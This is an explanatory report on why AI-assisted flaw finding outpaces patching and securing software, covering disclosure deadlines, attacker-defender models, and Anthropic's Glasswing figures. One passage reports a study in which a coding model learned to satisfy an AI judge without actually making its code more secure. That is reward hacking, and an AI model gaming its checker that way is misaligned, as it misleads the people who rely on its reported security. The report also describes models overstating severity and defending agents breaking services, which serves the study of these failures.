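# The gap between finding flaws and building secure software in AI-assisted defense

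## What finding, fixing and securing software involve

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm, such as reading someone's private files or taking over a machine. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. For decades, scarce experts spent a lot of time finding vulnerabilities, helped by automated tools that raised many false alarms. AI models now do a growing share of this work. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted 39,638 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Few entries record which tool found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the rise comes from AI.

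Finding a flaw makes a program safer only after someone confirms the flaw, repairs it, ships the repair and gets it onto the machines that run the program. Meanwhile, people and AI models keep writing new code with new flaws. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more visibly than the later steps.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose a volunteer is the maintainer of a free library (reusable code) that opens image files, so she decides which changes go in. A contributor sends her new code for picture captions. The code reads the caption's length from the file, then copies that many characters into a space that holds 64, without checking that the number is 64 or less. Every ordinary picture opens and the tests pass, so she accepts the change. A phone maker builds the library into its photo app, and nobody notices the flaw for six years.

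Then a researcher, or an AI system he runs, spots the missing check. So far he has only a suspicion. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, call this a candidate report and distinguish it from an accepted vulnerability, which the maintainer or a responsible security team has confirmed. To get his report accepted, the researcher makes a picture with an overlong caption, which crashes the library. That picture is a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows a reported flaw is real.

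He now writes to the maintainer in private. She may need a lot of detail from him. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the rules for reporting flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, requires the affected versions, a description, the conditions under which the problem occurs and a way to reproduce it. Kernel developers do not count a problem as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it. They also complain that many reports concern bugs they have already fixed. Deciding whether a report is real, how serious it is and what to do first is called triage.

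The maintainer, or the researcher on her behalf, writes a patch, a change to code meant to remove the vulnerability. The obvious patch rejects any caption longer than 64 characters. The crash stops and the tests pass, but the image format allows captions of 200 characters, so the library now rejects valid pictures. The patch also misses a second function that copies picture titles in the same unsafe way. A clean fix removes the cause of a flaw without adding a new one or changing what the software should do. Lbath and colleagues judge AI-written patches by much the same standard, and treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

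Once the maintainer has a clean fix, she releases a new version. The phone maker still uses an old version, so someone also has to write a backport, a copy of the fix adapted to the older code. The flaw gets a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can identify it in the same way. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, organisations authorised by the program, including software vendors, assign the identifiers and publish the records.

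The phone is still vulnerable until its maker takes in the repaired library, tests its app and sends out an update, and the owner installs it. Writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, Willis (2025) calls the delay before the maker takes in the repaired library the "upstream patch gap". He considers a flaw fixed for the user only when the update is on the device. In a company or hospital, an administrator installs the update and should also verify that it worked.

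So at least four parties have handled one missing check: the finder, the maintainer, the phone maker and the phone's owner. Sometimes there is also a coordinator, which CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes as an outside body that receives reports and brings the parties together when a flaw affects many vendors. CERT/CC has done this job since 1988.

Real flaws are lost or delayed at every stage between discovery and repair. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes counts from its search of open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of them without that outside review, and had patched 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, so the share patched will probably rise.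 Anthropic says that human triage and review limit how many flaws it discloses, and that a patch included in the count may not have reached many users.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

The researcher in the example told the maintainer before the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It usually comes with a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which the finder publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. The deadline pushes vendors to act, and withholding the details until then keeps attackers from learning about a flaw that users cannot yet remove.

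The 90-day disclosure deadline is a custom that finders chose, and it rests on two guesses. The first is that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year, which implies a chance of roughly 1.4% over 90 days. The second guess is that people take weeks to write a fix.

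AI has made it harder to keep a flaw secret, both before and after it is patched. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different parties now find the same flaw more often, though it gives no figure. Linux maintainers ask people to treat any bug found with AI help as already public, because several researchers tend to report the same one at once. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. From 2021, Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 more for users to install the fix. She argues that the extra 30 days no longer protect anyone.

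The deadlines are therefore getting shorter. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report in nearly all cases, and will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. For reports from 1 January 2027 onward, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Its policy allows extensions and sets a target of seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

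A shorter deadline helps only if vendors can meet it. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut could expose users to flaws with no fix, and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline. Silvanovich accepted this argument, so the reduction comes in steps.

### How an AI agent works on code

An AI coding agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from text and code to produce more of it, connected to the tools a programmer would use. Given the image library, the agent lists the files, opens a few and searches for places that copy data. It forms a guess, perhaps that nothing limits the caption length, then writes a test picture, builds the library and runs it. The model receives the result as text. If the library did not crash, the agent reads more code, revises the guess and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. Repair follows the same loop. Linux kernel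 documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* instructs agents to build each fix, test it, drop it if it fails and try another. The loop works best with an automatic check, a test that a machine can run to score a result. A crash is an excellent check for a suspected memory error, but it is much harder to create an automatic check that a patch leaves every legitimate picture working.

### Comparative advantage and the backlog

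In economics, one worker has an absolute advantage over another at a task if she uses fewer resources to do it, and a comparative advantage if she gives up less other work to do it.

Suppose an expert needs ten hours to find a flaw and ten to fix one, while an AI system needs one hour to find a flaw and five to fix one. The AI has an absolute advantage at both tasks. But in the time each takes to fix one flaw, the AI could find five and the expert only one. The AI therefore has a comparative advantage in finding flaws, and the expert has one in fixing them, even though she is slower at both. So evidence that AI is relatively better at finding flaws isn't evidence that it is bad at fixing them.

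The same numbers produce a backlog if the people who look for flaws and the people who fix them each have 100 hours a month. AI cuts the time needed to find a flaw to a tenth, and the time needed to fix one to half.

| | Found per month | Fixed per month | Growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| With AI, separate budgets | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| With AI, one shared budget of 200 hours | 33 | 33 | 0 |

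In the second row, both jobs have improved and the fixers get through twice as much as before, but the backlog still grows by 80 flaws a month. The third row has the same AI and the same total hours, but a single owner can move hours from searching to fixing. That owner spends six hours per flaw, clears 33 a month and has no backlog. The backlog grows in this example because the two jobs differ in speed and are done by separate people with separate budgets.

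The backlog of unfixed flaws may also stop growing on its own. If the library holds 1,000 flaws and nobody adds more, the finders will have found them all after ten months, and the fixers will finish in month fifty. It is an open question whether real software ever runs out of flaws this way.

Pesoli and colleagues, who work at or with the security companies Bynario and Vanta, offer a way to see where the cost goes. Rearranged to give the cost of one accepted fix, their formula is

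cost per accepted fix = (g + v) / p + r + t

where g is the cost of producing one candidate, v the cost of checking it, p the share of candidates that are real, r the cost of preparing a patch with its tests, and t the cost to the maintainer of triage, review and release. AI has pushed g down a long way. But even if g fell to zero, v/p + r + t would remain. The share p matters a great deal here: if half the candidates are real, someone checks two for every real flaw, and if one in twenty is real, someone checks twenty. The formula is bookkeeping and does not predict prices, as Pesoli and colleagues say themselves. Nothing in it prevents AI from lowering v, r and t as well.

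An early case from the Firefox browser followed the same pattern. According to Anthropic, three of its researchers checked the first flaw that Claude had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, then filed it with a proposed patch. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program, each still only a candidate flaw.

### What "fundamental" and "contingent" mean

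The gap is fundamental if removing flaws from the software people use, and preventing new ones, would still lag behind finding them no matter how capable models became. It is contingent if it comes from how developers train models, which tools the models have, who pays for which work, or how projects and companies organise themselves. A contingent gap can still last for decades if nobody pays to close it.

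Showing that the gap is fundamental takes different evidence from showing that it is contingent. "However capable models become" includes models that do not exist yet, so no series of test scores can establish that a gap is fundamental. Fixing might trail finding through five generations of models merely because crashes are easy to score and developers trained all five on them. The case for a fundamental gap has to come from the tasks themselves, and the main argument is that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender has to rule out all of them. A contingent gap is easier to demonstrate. If someone keeps the model the same and changes only the training data, tools, budget or organisation, any part of the gap that closes was not fundamental.

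Some existing evidence suggests that the gap between finding and fixing flaws is contingent, at least for writing patches. Lbath and colleagues date the first agents that could patch real software without human help, with most results holding up, to October 2025, four months after agents reached the same level at finding flaws. The Linux kernel documentation states that an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it, apart from "a few very rare cases", but this is the judgement of experienced maintainers, not a measurement.

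In the programs that Lbath and colleagues compared, maintainers had fixed 5 to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, against 58 to 94% of those from programs that selected their reports more carefully. The difference seems to come from how the programs were organised, but they also differed in their targets and in the severity and age of the flaws, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of organisation.

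The time it takes to release a fix has hardly changed in a decade. At the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, just within the program's 120-day deadline. The tools for writing patches changed greatly over that period, so the steady median suggests that deadlines and release schedules affect release times more than the difficulty of the repair does.

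## Why finding one flaw is easier than ruling out all of them

The researcher needed only one picture that caused a crash to prove that the image library had a flaw. Showing that the library is safe is harder for the maintainer, because her claim covers every picture that anyone could make. Even a 100-byte file can take more than 10^240 different values, so she cannot try them all, and testing a billion harmless pictures would not prove that the next one is harmless.

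One example proves that a bad input exists, but no number of examples proves that none does. This is the main argument that the gap between finding flaws and building secure software is fundamental. It doesn't depend on how skilled attackers or defenders are, so better models won't eliminate the gap.

The maintainer can also rule out a flaw without trying every input. Suppose she enlarges the space for captions to the 200 characters that the format allows, and makes the library reject anything longer. Every caption now either fits or never gets copied. That argument covers all captions, and a reader can check it about as easily as a crash. But she needs one such argument for each place where the library copies data, and more for flaws unrelated to copying. The number of arguments grows with the program, and the researcher needs to find only one that she missed.

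### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about how programs behave, where "non-trivial" means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program is secure is such a question, so people sometimes cite Rice's result as proof that defenders cannot win.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is secure. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could build a new program that first runs P in a sealed-off space, where it can do no harm, and then copies a caption without checking its length. The new program is insecure if P eventually finishes and secure if P runs forever, because then it never reaches the dangerous copy. The checker would therefore also reveal whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do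 that for every program.

The attacker comes out of this slightly better off than the defender. A machine with unlimited time can try every input, a few steps of each at a time, and it will reach a crash sooner or later if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends. Nor can any fixed set of sound proof rules establish the safety of every program that is in fact safe. (Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a search of all their states would end, but far too late to help anyone.)

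But the checker that Rice's theorem rules out would have to be right about every program, including programs built to defeat it. A maintainer has only one program to check, and she can change it. If a tool can't determine whether her copying code is safe, she can rewrite the code in a form that the tool can analyze. Many compilers already work on this principle by rejecting any program they can't show to be free of certain errors, even though some of those programs would have run correctly. Engineers have also proved that some real programs meet a written security specification. Rice's theorem is a fundamental limit in the strict sense because it will apply to every future model, but defenders can avoid the task it limits.

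### Which skills are easy to train

A different argument concerns how models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model therefore improves fastest where good checks exist. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train a model on a task: people agree on what a good answer is, a machine can check an answer in seconds, it can check many answers at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank answers from worse to better.

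Searching for memory errors is well suited to training because the library either crashes or doesn't, the result arrives almost at once, and thousands of copies can run in parallel. Writing secure code is harder to train because the available checks are a poor measure of real security. If new code survives a set of attacks, the trainer learns little more than that those attacks failed. The contrast is weaker for flaws that don't cause crashes, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's invoices, because finding them also lacks a simple check.

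The obvious automatic check for secure code is a scanner, which looks for known bad patterns without running the code. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a clean scan counted for up to 40% of the reward. Every program came out clean, so they all got the same security score, which gave a model nothing to learn from. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that scanners cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, that many need a complete program that compiles, and that they are too slow to score the thousands of attempts in each training step.

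Wu and colleagues instead trained a model to score code, using collections of known flaws and their fixes. An empty program is always safe, so they deducted points when the code shrank or grew too much. Their measure of success gave credit for secure code only to the extent that it also worked. On this measure, their method improved models by about 10%, while earlier training methods made them worse by 14 to 54%. The scoring model still raised many false alarms. Averaged over four test sets, about 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable.

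A bad check can mislead the model that relies on it, which is worse than adding noise. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had the same model repair its own code for five rounds under different kinds of feedback, then graded the results with hidden tests of function and security. When the feedback came from an AI judge that read the code, the share of programs judged secure rose by 16 points, but the hidden tests showed no improvement because the coding model had learned to satisfy the judge.

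Their own method did much better, raising the share of programs that passed the hidden tests from 61% to 87%. One AI model writes small attack programs and runs them against the new code. A separate set of checks, with an AI judge for unclear cases, then examines a record of what happened. Judging a recorded run is easier than judging code. In a direct comparison, one model judged 88% of runs correctly but was right only 61% of the time when it read the source code.

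So developers can build better checks for secure code, partly by using the skill of finding flaws. The training argument therefore supports a contingent gap, one that better checks could narrow. But the gains shrink in larger programs. When Le and colleagues tried the method inside coding agents that edit whole projects, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points, to between 17% and 25%. They also point out that a clean result means only that no attack succeeded, the same limitation the maintainer faced when testing with harmless pictures.

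### Anderson's million flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) tried to quantify the attacker's advantage. He imagined a product the size of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. The attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, which together are worth 10 million hours of testing a year.

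After a year the attacker has found about one bug. The defender has found about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is almost certainly not among them, and the attacker can still get in despite the defender putting in 10,000 times as many hours. Even if only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find one that does, which is still a hundredth of the defender's total. (Anderson originally printed 100,000 bugs and 10% for the defender, which are ten times too high for his other figures. When he repeated the example in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his 2020 textbook, he gave both sides ten times as many hours, which makes the numbers agree.)

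The general formula is

expected usable flaws = N × (1 − e^(−a/T)) × e^(−d/T)

where N is the number of flaws, T the average number of hours it takes to find a particular one, a the attacker's hours and d the defender's. The middle term is the chance that the attacker has found a given flaw, and the last term is the chance that the defender has missed it.

The formula assumes that the defender fixes every flaw as soon as the defender finds it, that all flaws are equally hard to find, and that the two searches are independent. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can expect to have found and still be able to use if AI multiplies both sides' effort by the same factor. In the last two columns, the defender has fixed only 99% or 90% of the flaws it found by the time the attacker acts.

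| Effort of both sides | Attacker's hours | Defender's hours | All fixed at once | 99% fixed | 90% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| × 10 | 10,000 | 100 million | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| × 100 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 36.8 | 37.4 | 43.1 |
| × 1,000 | 1 million | 10 billion | 0.05 | 10 | 100 |

With instant fixes, a hundredfold increase in effort raises the attacker's average number of usable flaws from about 1 to about 37. A thousandfold increase leaves an average of 0.05, or less than one chance in twenty of having any. The number peaks when the defender has spent a billion hours, the average time needed to find any particular flaw. It then falls because few flaws remain for the defender to miss.

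The last row also shows how much depends on repair. At a thousand times the effort, the defender has found nearly all of the million flaws. If 1% of them are still waiting for a fix, the attacker will have found about ten of those 10,000 on his own. If the defender fixed only one flaw in eight before the attacker acted, roughly the share patched so far in Anthropic's open-source search, the attacker would have about 875 usable flaws. In this model, then, the attacker's remaining advantage over a defender with very powerful search comes from slow repair, and even a small backlog is dangerous because the attacker needs only one flaw.

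### When some flaws are harder to find than others

In real programs, some flaws turn up within minutes and others stay hidden for decades. Anderson analyzed how this affects testing in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Testers find the easy flaws early and then progress more and more slowly. In large systems, the rate at which new failures appear after t hours of testing falls roughly as K/t, where K is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code. Studies of IBM's mainframe operating systems first documented this pattern in the 1980s. It explains the engineers' rule of thumb that a system needs a million hours of testing before it will run for a million hours without failing.

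If the attacker searches for a hours and the defender has searched for d, adding up that rate gives

expected usable flaws = K × ln(1 + a/d)

The formula depends only on the ratio of a to d, so if AI multiplies both by 100, the result stays the same. Anderson concluded more generally that making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally, unless something else favours one side.

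This weakens the hopeful result in the last row of the table, where the attacker's chances fell sharply because all the flaws were equally hard and the defender could find them all at around the same time. When difficulty varies widely, the defender clears the easy flaws and both sides move on to harder ones. The K/t pattern can't continue forever, because a program of fixed size has a hardest flaw, and a defender who searches long enough will find that one too. We would need measurements to know how close real software is to that point. Like the earlier formula, this one holds only if the defender fixes flaws instantly. If the defender leaves a constant share of the known flaws unfixed, more search on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use.

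### Investment that favors attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found the same rise and fall in a simpler model, and then asked how general it is. Their attacker is looking for zero-days, flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about. If the system has N flaws, and A and D are the numbers that the attacker and defender find, the attacker can expect

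A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, as long as neither side has found them all. Take a system with ten flaws and two equally good searchers. If each finds one, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, he expects 2.5. At nine each, the figure is back to 0.9, and at ten each it is zero.

The early rise happens because two people searching at random seldom find the same flaws, so as both search more, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender doesn't know about. The later fall happens because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Attackers can walk through any gap, so half a wall is much less than half as useful as a whole one. They found a similar pattern in a model of ground invasions but doubted it would hold for missile defense, where a defender probably can't fill the sky with interceptors.

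They also applied the model to automated tools for finding flaws, and judged the short-term effect ambiguous. Better tools amount to more investment by both sides, which at first favors the attacker. But people who use similar tools find similar flaws, which favors the defender, and Anthropic already sees this overlap growing. In Anderson's example, the defender had only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. That chance could be far higher if both sides run the same AI model on the same code, but this helps only if the defender looks first and fixes the bug quickly.

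Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defense would have a decisive long-run advantage if defenders could find large majorities of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones arrived. Keeping ahead of new flaws is hard because real products change every week, and their model leaves out new code altogether. The model also stops counting a flaw once both sides have found it, which again assumes that the defender has fixed it. Its case for defense therefore fails when defenders have a backlog of known flaws they haven't fixed.

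### What the defender has that the attacker lacks

All these formulas treat attackers and defenders as the same kind of searcher with different budgets. In practice, defenders can do several things that attackers cannot.

A company that writes closed-source software can find flaws more easily than attackers can because it has the source code. Anderson doubted that this advantage would matter much for long. Even if the source made each of a few dozen inside testers 100 times as effective, he argued, tens of thousands of outside beta testers would soon do more testing in total. That balance could change now that a company can rent enough computing time to do the work of many thousands of inside testers. Open-source developers don't have this advantage, since attackers can read the same code.

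First access is worth more before a release, because nobody is running the program yet and a fix reaches every future user with no extra work. If a reviewer had caught the missing length check at the start, the repair would have taken minutes and no phone would have needed an update. Searching before release therefore comes closest to the instant fixes that the formulas require, but it doesn't help with the enormous amount of code already in use.

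The defender's largest advantage is the ability to redesign the product. Anderson noted that if half of a product's serious bugs were overflows of one type, a new compiler might remove them all at once. In his 2020 version, he imagined that such flaws made up 90% of the total. For the million flaws in the table, removing 90% would cut the number the attacker can expect to find from 0.99 to about 0.1. To get the same result from search alone, the defender would need about 230 times as many hours of testing. In practice, though, Anderson observed that compiler defenses against these overflows had taken years and still did not quite work.

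He also suggested making the part of the system that security depends on so small that testers could find every bug in it. He did not expect this to happen soon because it would make applications harder to write, and companies like Microsoft compete for developers. These commercial incentives could change, though they may last a long time.

A defender can also put several barriers in an attacker's way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" among the attacker's advantages and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the defender's. Both can be true, because a single flaw may get an attacker past one barrier but not the next. If each barrier stops nine attempts in ten, independently of the others, one more barrier cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts. The barriers may not be independent, however, since one flaw in a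 shared component can open several at once.

For reasons like these, an analysis from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, rejects the idea that attackers have the advantage throughout cyberspace. It argues that the balance between attack and defense is meaningful only for a specific operation with a specific goal, between specific adversaries.

### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

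Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested one such case in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all four agents ran Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had the administrator's password to their machine, while the attackers had only a network address. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points whenever its own services went down.

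Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at each job. The researchers compared how often attackers got in with how often defenders succeeded, using three definitions of a successful defense.

| Result | Share of 46 attempts | Difference from the attackers' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% | significant (p = 0.019) |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% | not significant (p = 0.81) |
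| As above, and nobody broke in | 15.2% | not significant (p = 0.21) |

Under the loosest definition of success, the defenders were well ahead, but their lead disappeared once they also had to keep the machine working. Defending agents often broke services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. More than half of the successful patches did not count under the stricter definition. The contest is good evidence that, at least for this model, patching a flaw is much easier than patching it without breaking something else.

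The experiment by Balassone and colleagues is weaker evidence about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They describe the stricter results as near-parity, but 46 attempts are too few to show that. On the strictest definition of success, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The definitions also measure different things. A defender that patched nothing was scored as failing even if its machine stayed safe. Judged only by whether anyone broke in, defenders succeeded on 33 of the 46 machines (72%), often because the attackers ran out of time or never found the flaw.

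The results are also hard to generalize. The model dates from May 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The platform withdrew this type of match in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there with newer models. The agents sometimes needed human help, and fifteen minutes was too short for many multi-step attacks. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested and recommend to defenders.

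The contest also left out most of the work that follows a repair. Each defender had full control of one machine, and a patch took effect as soon as the agent applied it, without a maintainer having to review it or users having to install it.

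## Finding flaws and confirming that they are real

Finding flaws is the defender's first task and the one AI does best. In the strongest results Lbath and colleagues collected, more than nine in ten reports from AI systems described a real flaw in real software. A security firm checked the flaws reported by Aikido Attack, a commercially available agent, and confirmed 96% of them. In October 2026, researchers used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), to search production code, and 94.5% of its reports were correct.

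Models make far more mistakes when they judge code by reading it once. In *The state of AI for security*, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, tested twelve models, including its own, on 9,695 samples of code. About half contained a flaw, and the rest looked dangerous but had some protection that made them safe. When AWS asked only whether the code was vulnerable, the models missed at most about 5% of the flaws but flagged 41% to 99% of the safe samples. When AWS asked for proof that an attack would work, the models flagged fewer of the safe samples, 10% to 64%, but missed 7% to 44% of the flaws. AWS deliberately made the test hard by discarding samples that leading models easily got right, and newer models have appeared since.

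False alarms matter even more in real programs, where most code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 100 of which contain a flaw, and a model flags 95 of the flawed functions but also 40% of the safe ones. That gives 95 real candidates and 3,960 false ones, so about one in 43 is real. An agent then tests each candidate by trying to trigger the flaw. If it confirms 80% of the real candidates and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the false ones, it reports 76 real flaws and about 4 false ones. About 95% of its reports are right, but 24 of the 100 flaws go unreported, including 19 that the model had flagged.

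This kind of testing probably explains much of the difference between AWS's results and the high rates above. AWS doubts that testing helps as much in judging whether code is safe, because no single test can confirm that it is.

### How a candidate becomes a finding

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has reviewed it.

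A reviewer first reproduces the problem, as the researcher did with his crashing picture, and then judges how severe it is. A crash that only closes the photo app is a nuisance, while one that lets a stranger read private files is critical. The same mistake may not matter at all if it is in a function that no program calls.

The reviewer also checks whether somebody has already reported or fixed the flaw. One missing length check can cause hundreds of different pictures to crash the program, and each crash looks like a new flaw until someone traces it to the same line of code. Some duplicates get through even when the review is careful. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals because many of its reported findings duplicated others it had reported, and it had withdrawn some more.

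### Anthropic's funnel

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the following counts for its open-source search, as of May 2026.

| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, from more than 1,000 projects | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
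| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |

Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic did most of the reviewing, and Anthropic assessed a few candidates itself. Some of the flaws were serious, including one in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates and confirmed 62.4% of those as high or critical flaws. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and concluded that the model had probably found nearly 3,900 such flaws. This estimate holds only if the 4,450 unassessed candidates resemble the assessed ones. If the reviewers began with the clearest cases, the true number is lower.

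The May figures also cover almost none of the less serious candidates. A chart in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) gives 1,900 reviewed candidates in total, across all severities. So reviewers had looked at only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates that the model rated medium or low.

By 2 November the firms had reviewed more than three times as many candidates, but the number still unreviewed had risen from about 21,100 to 31,600. The later count also includes findings from other Claude models. Anthropic has sent some of these to maintainers without a review. There was also a backlog of confirmed flaws in May, when 827 that Anthropic believed were of high or critical severity had passed review but had not yet reached the maintainers.

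### Disagreement about severity

The reviewers disputed the model's severity ratings more often than the existence of the flaws. They rated 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, almost a third, below high severity.

The agreement looks better in November's figures. The firms gave 88% of 1,868 findings exactly the same rating as Claude did. But the sample included only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Because Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws, the sample probably leaves out many findings that the firms had downgraded. Even in this group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, and they rated most of the others "high".

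Maintainers often rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude has no access to when it rates a flaw. If so, better code analysis alone would not remove the disagreement. The model would also need information about how people use the software and what the project promises to protect.

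### When a real bug is not a vulnerability

Maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and servers, have published unusually detailed accounts of what AI found in their code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan of about 178,000 lines that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl already documents and one was an ordinary bug.

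In November 2026 curl received a much larger batch from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers sorted the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as follows:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

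The reports identified a real problem in 91% of cases and a vulnerability in 11%, and a company could accurately advertise either figure. Anthropic's "true positive" rate is based on a standard between these two. It counts duplicates of flaws already reported, and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they lie outside what the project tries to defend against. A true positive rate of 94% therefore doesn't mean that 94% of the reports describe a new vulnerability that maintainers want to fix.

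Curl is an extreme case, because people and tools had searched its code for years before these scans. The project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low. Other projects may well see a higher share. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, searched its own systems with Mythos Preview and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

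### Flaws that the search missed

Nobody knows how many flaws Mythos Preview missed in those 1,000 projects, so the funnel lacks the most important number for a defender. An agent that reported only one flaw per project and was always right would have a perfect true positive rate, even if it missed a hundred others in each.

Researchers can measure how often a model misses flaws when they know the answer in advance, as AWS did with its prepared samples. But a model that receives a short piece of code and a direct question has an easier task than one that must decide where to look in a large program. Lbath and colleagues point out that the missed flaws in real software are unknown, so they graded AI systems by the share of reported results that were correct.

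Curl's experience hints that scans miss some flaws. While Stenberg was still writing about the May scan, researchers sent him more suspected flaws. Anthropic's scanner then found five more vulnerabilities in November, although some of those could be in code added since May. Stenberg wants to keep scanning with different models until they stop finding problems, but curl could still contain flaws that those models can't detect.

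The funnel also can't show how much better AI is than people. No human team searched the same projects with a similar budget, and Anthropic's counts do not include the amount of computing each finding required.

### Schneier's objection and the sealed findings

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was unconvinced by the May figures. He objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that something about the data looked "fishy". His main complaint was that Anthropic released no details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders therefore could not check its most impressive claims.

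Anthropic had already started a public list that would allow some checking later. According to Garrity, it first appeared on 22 May, the same day as the May figures. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the list contains a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Changing the description changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash alone. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic releases the description and readers can confirm that it matches the hash. By 2 November, the list held 7,349 hashes and linked to more than 90 public CVE records, including records for flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the FreeBSD operating system.

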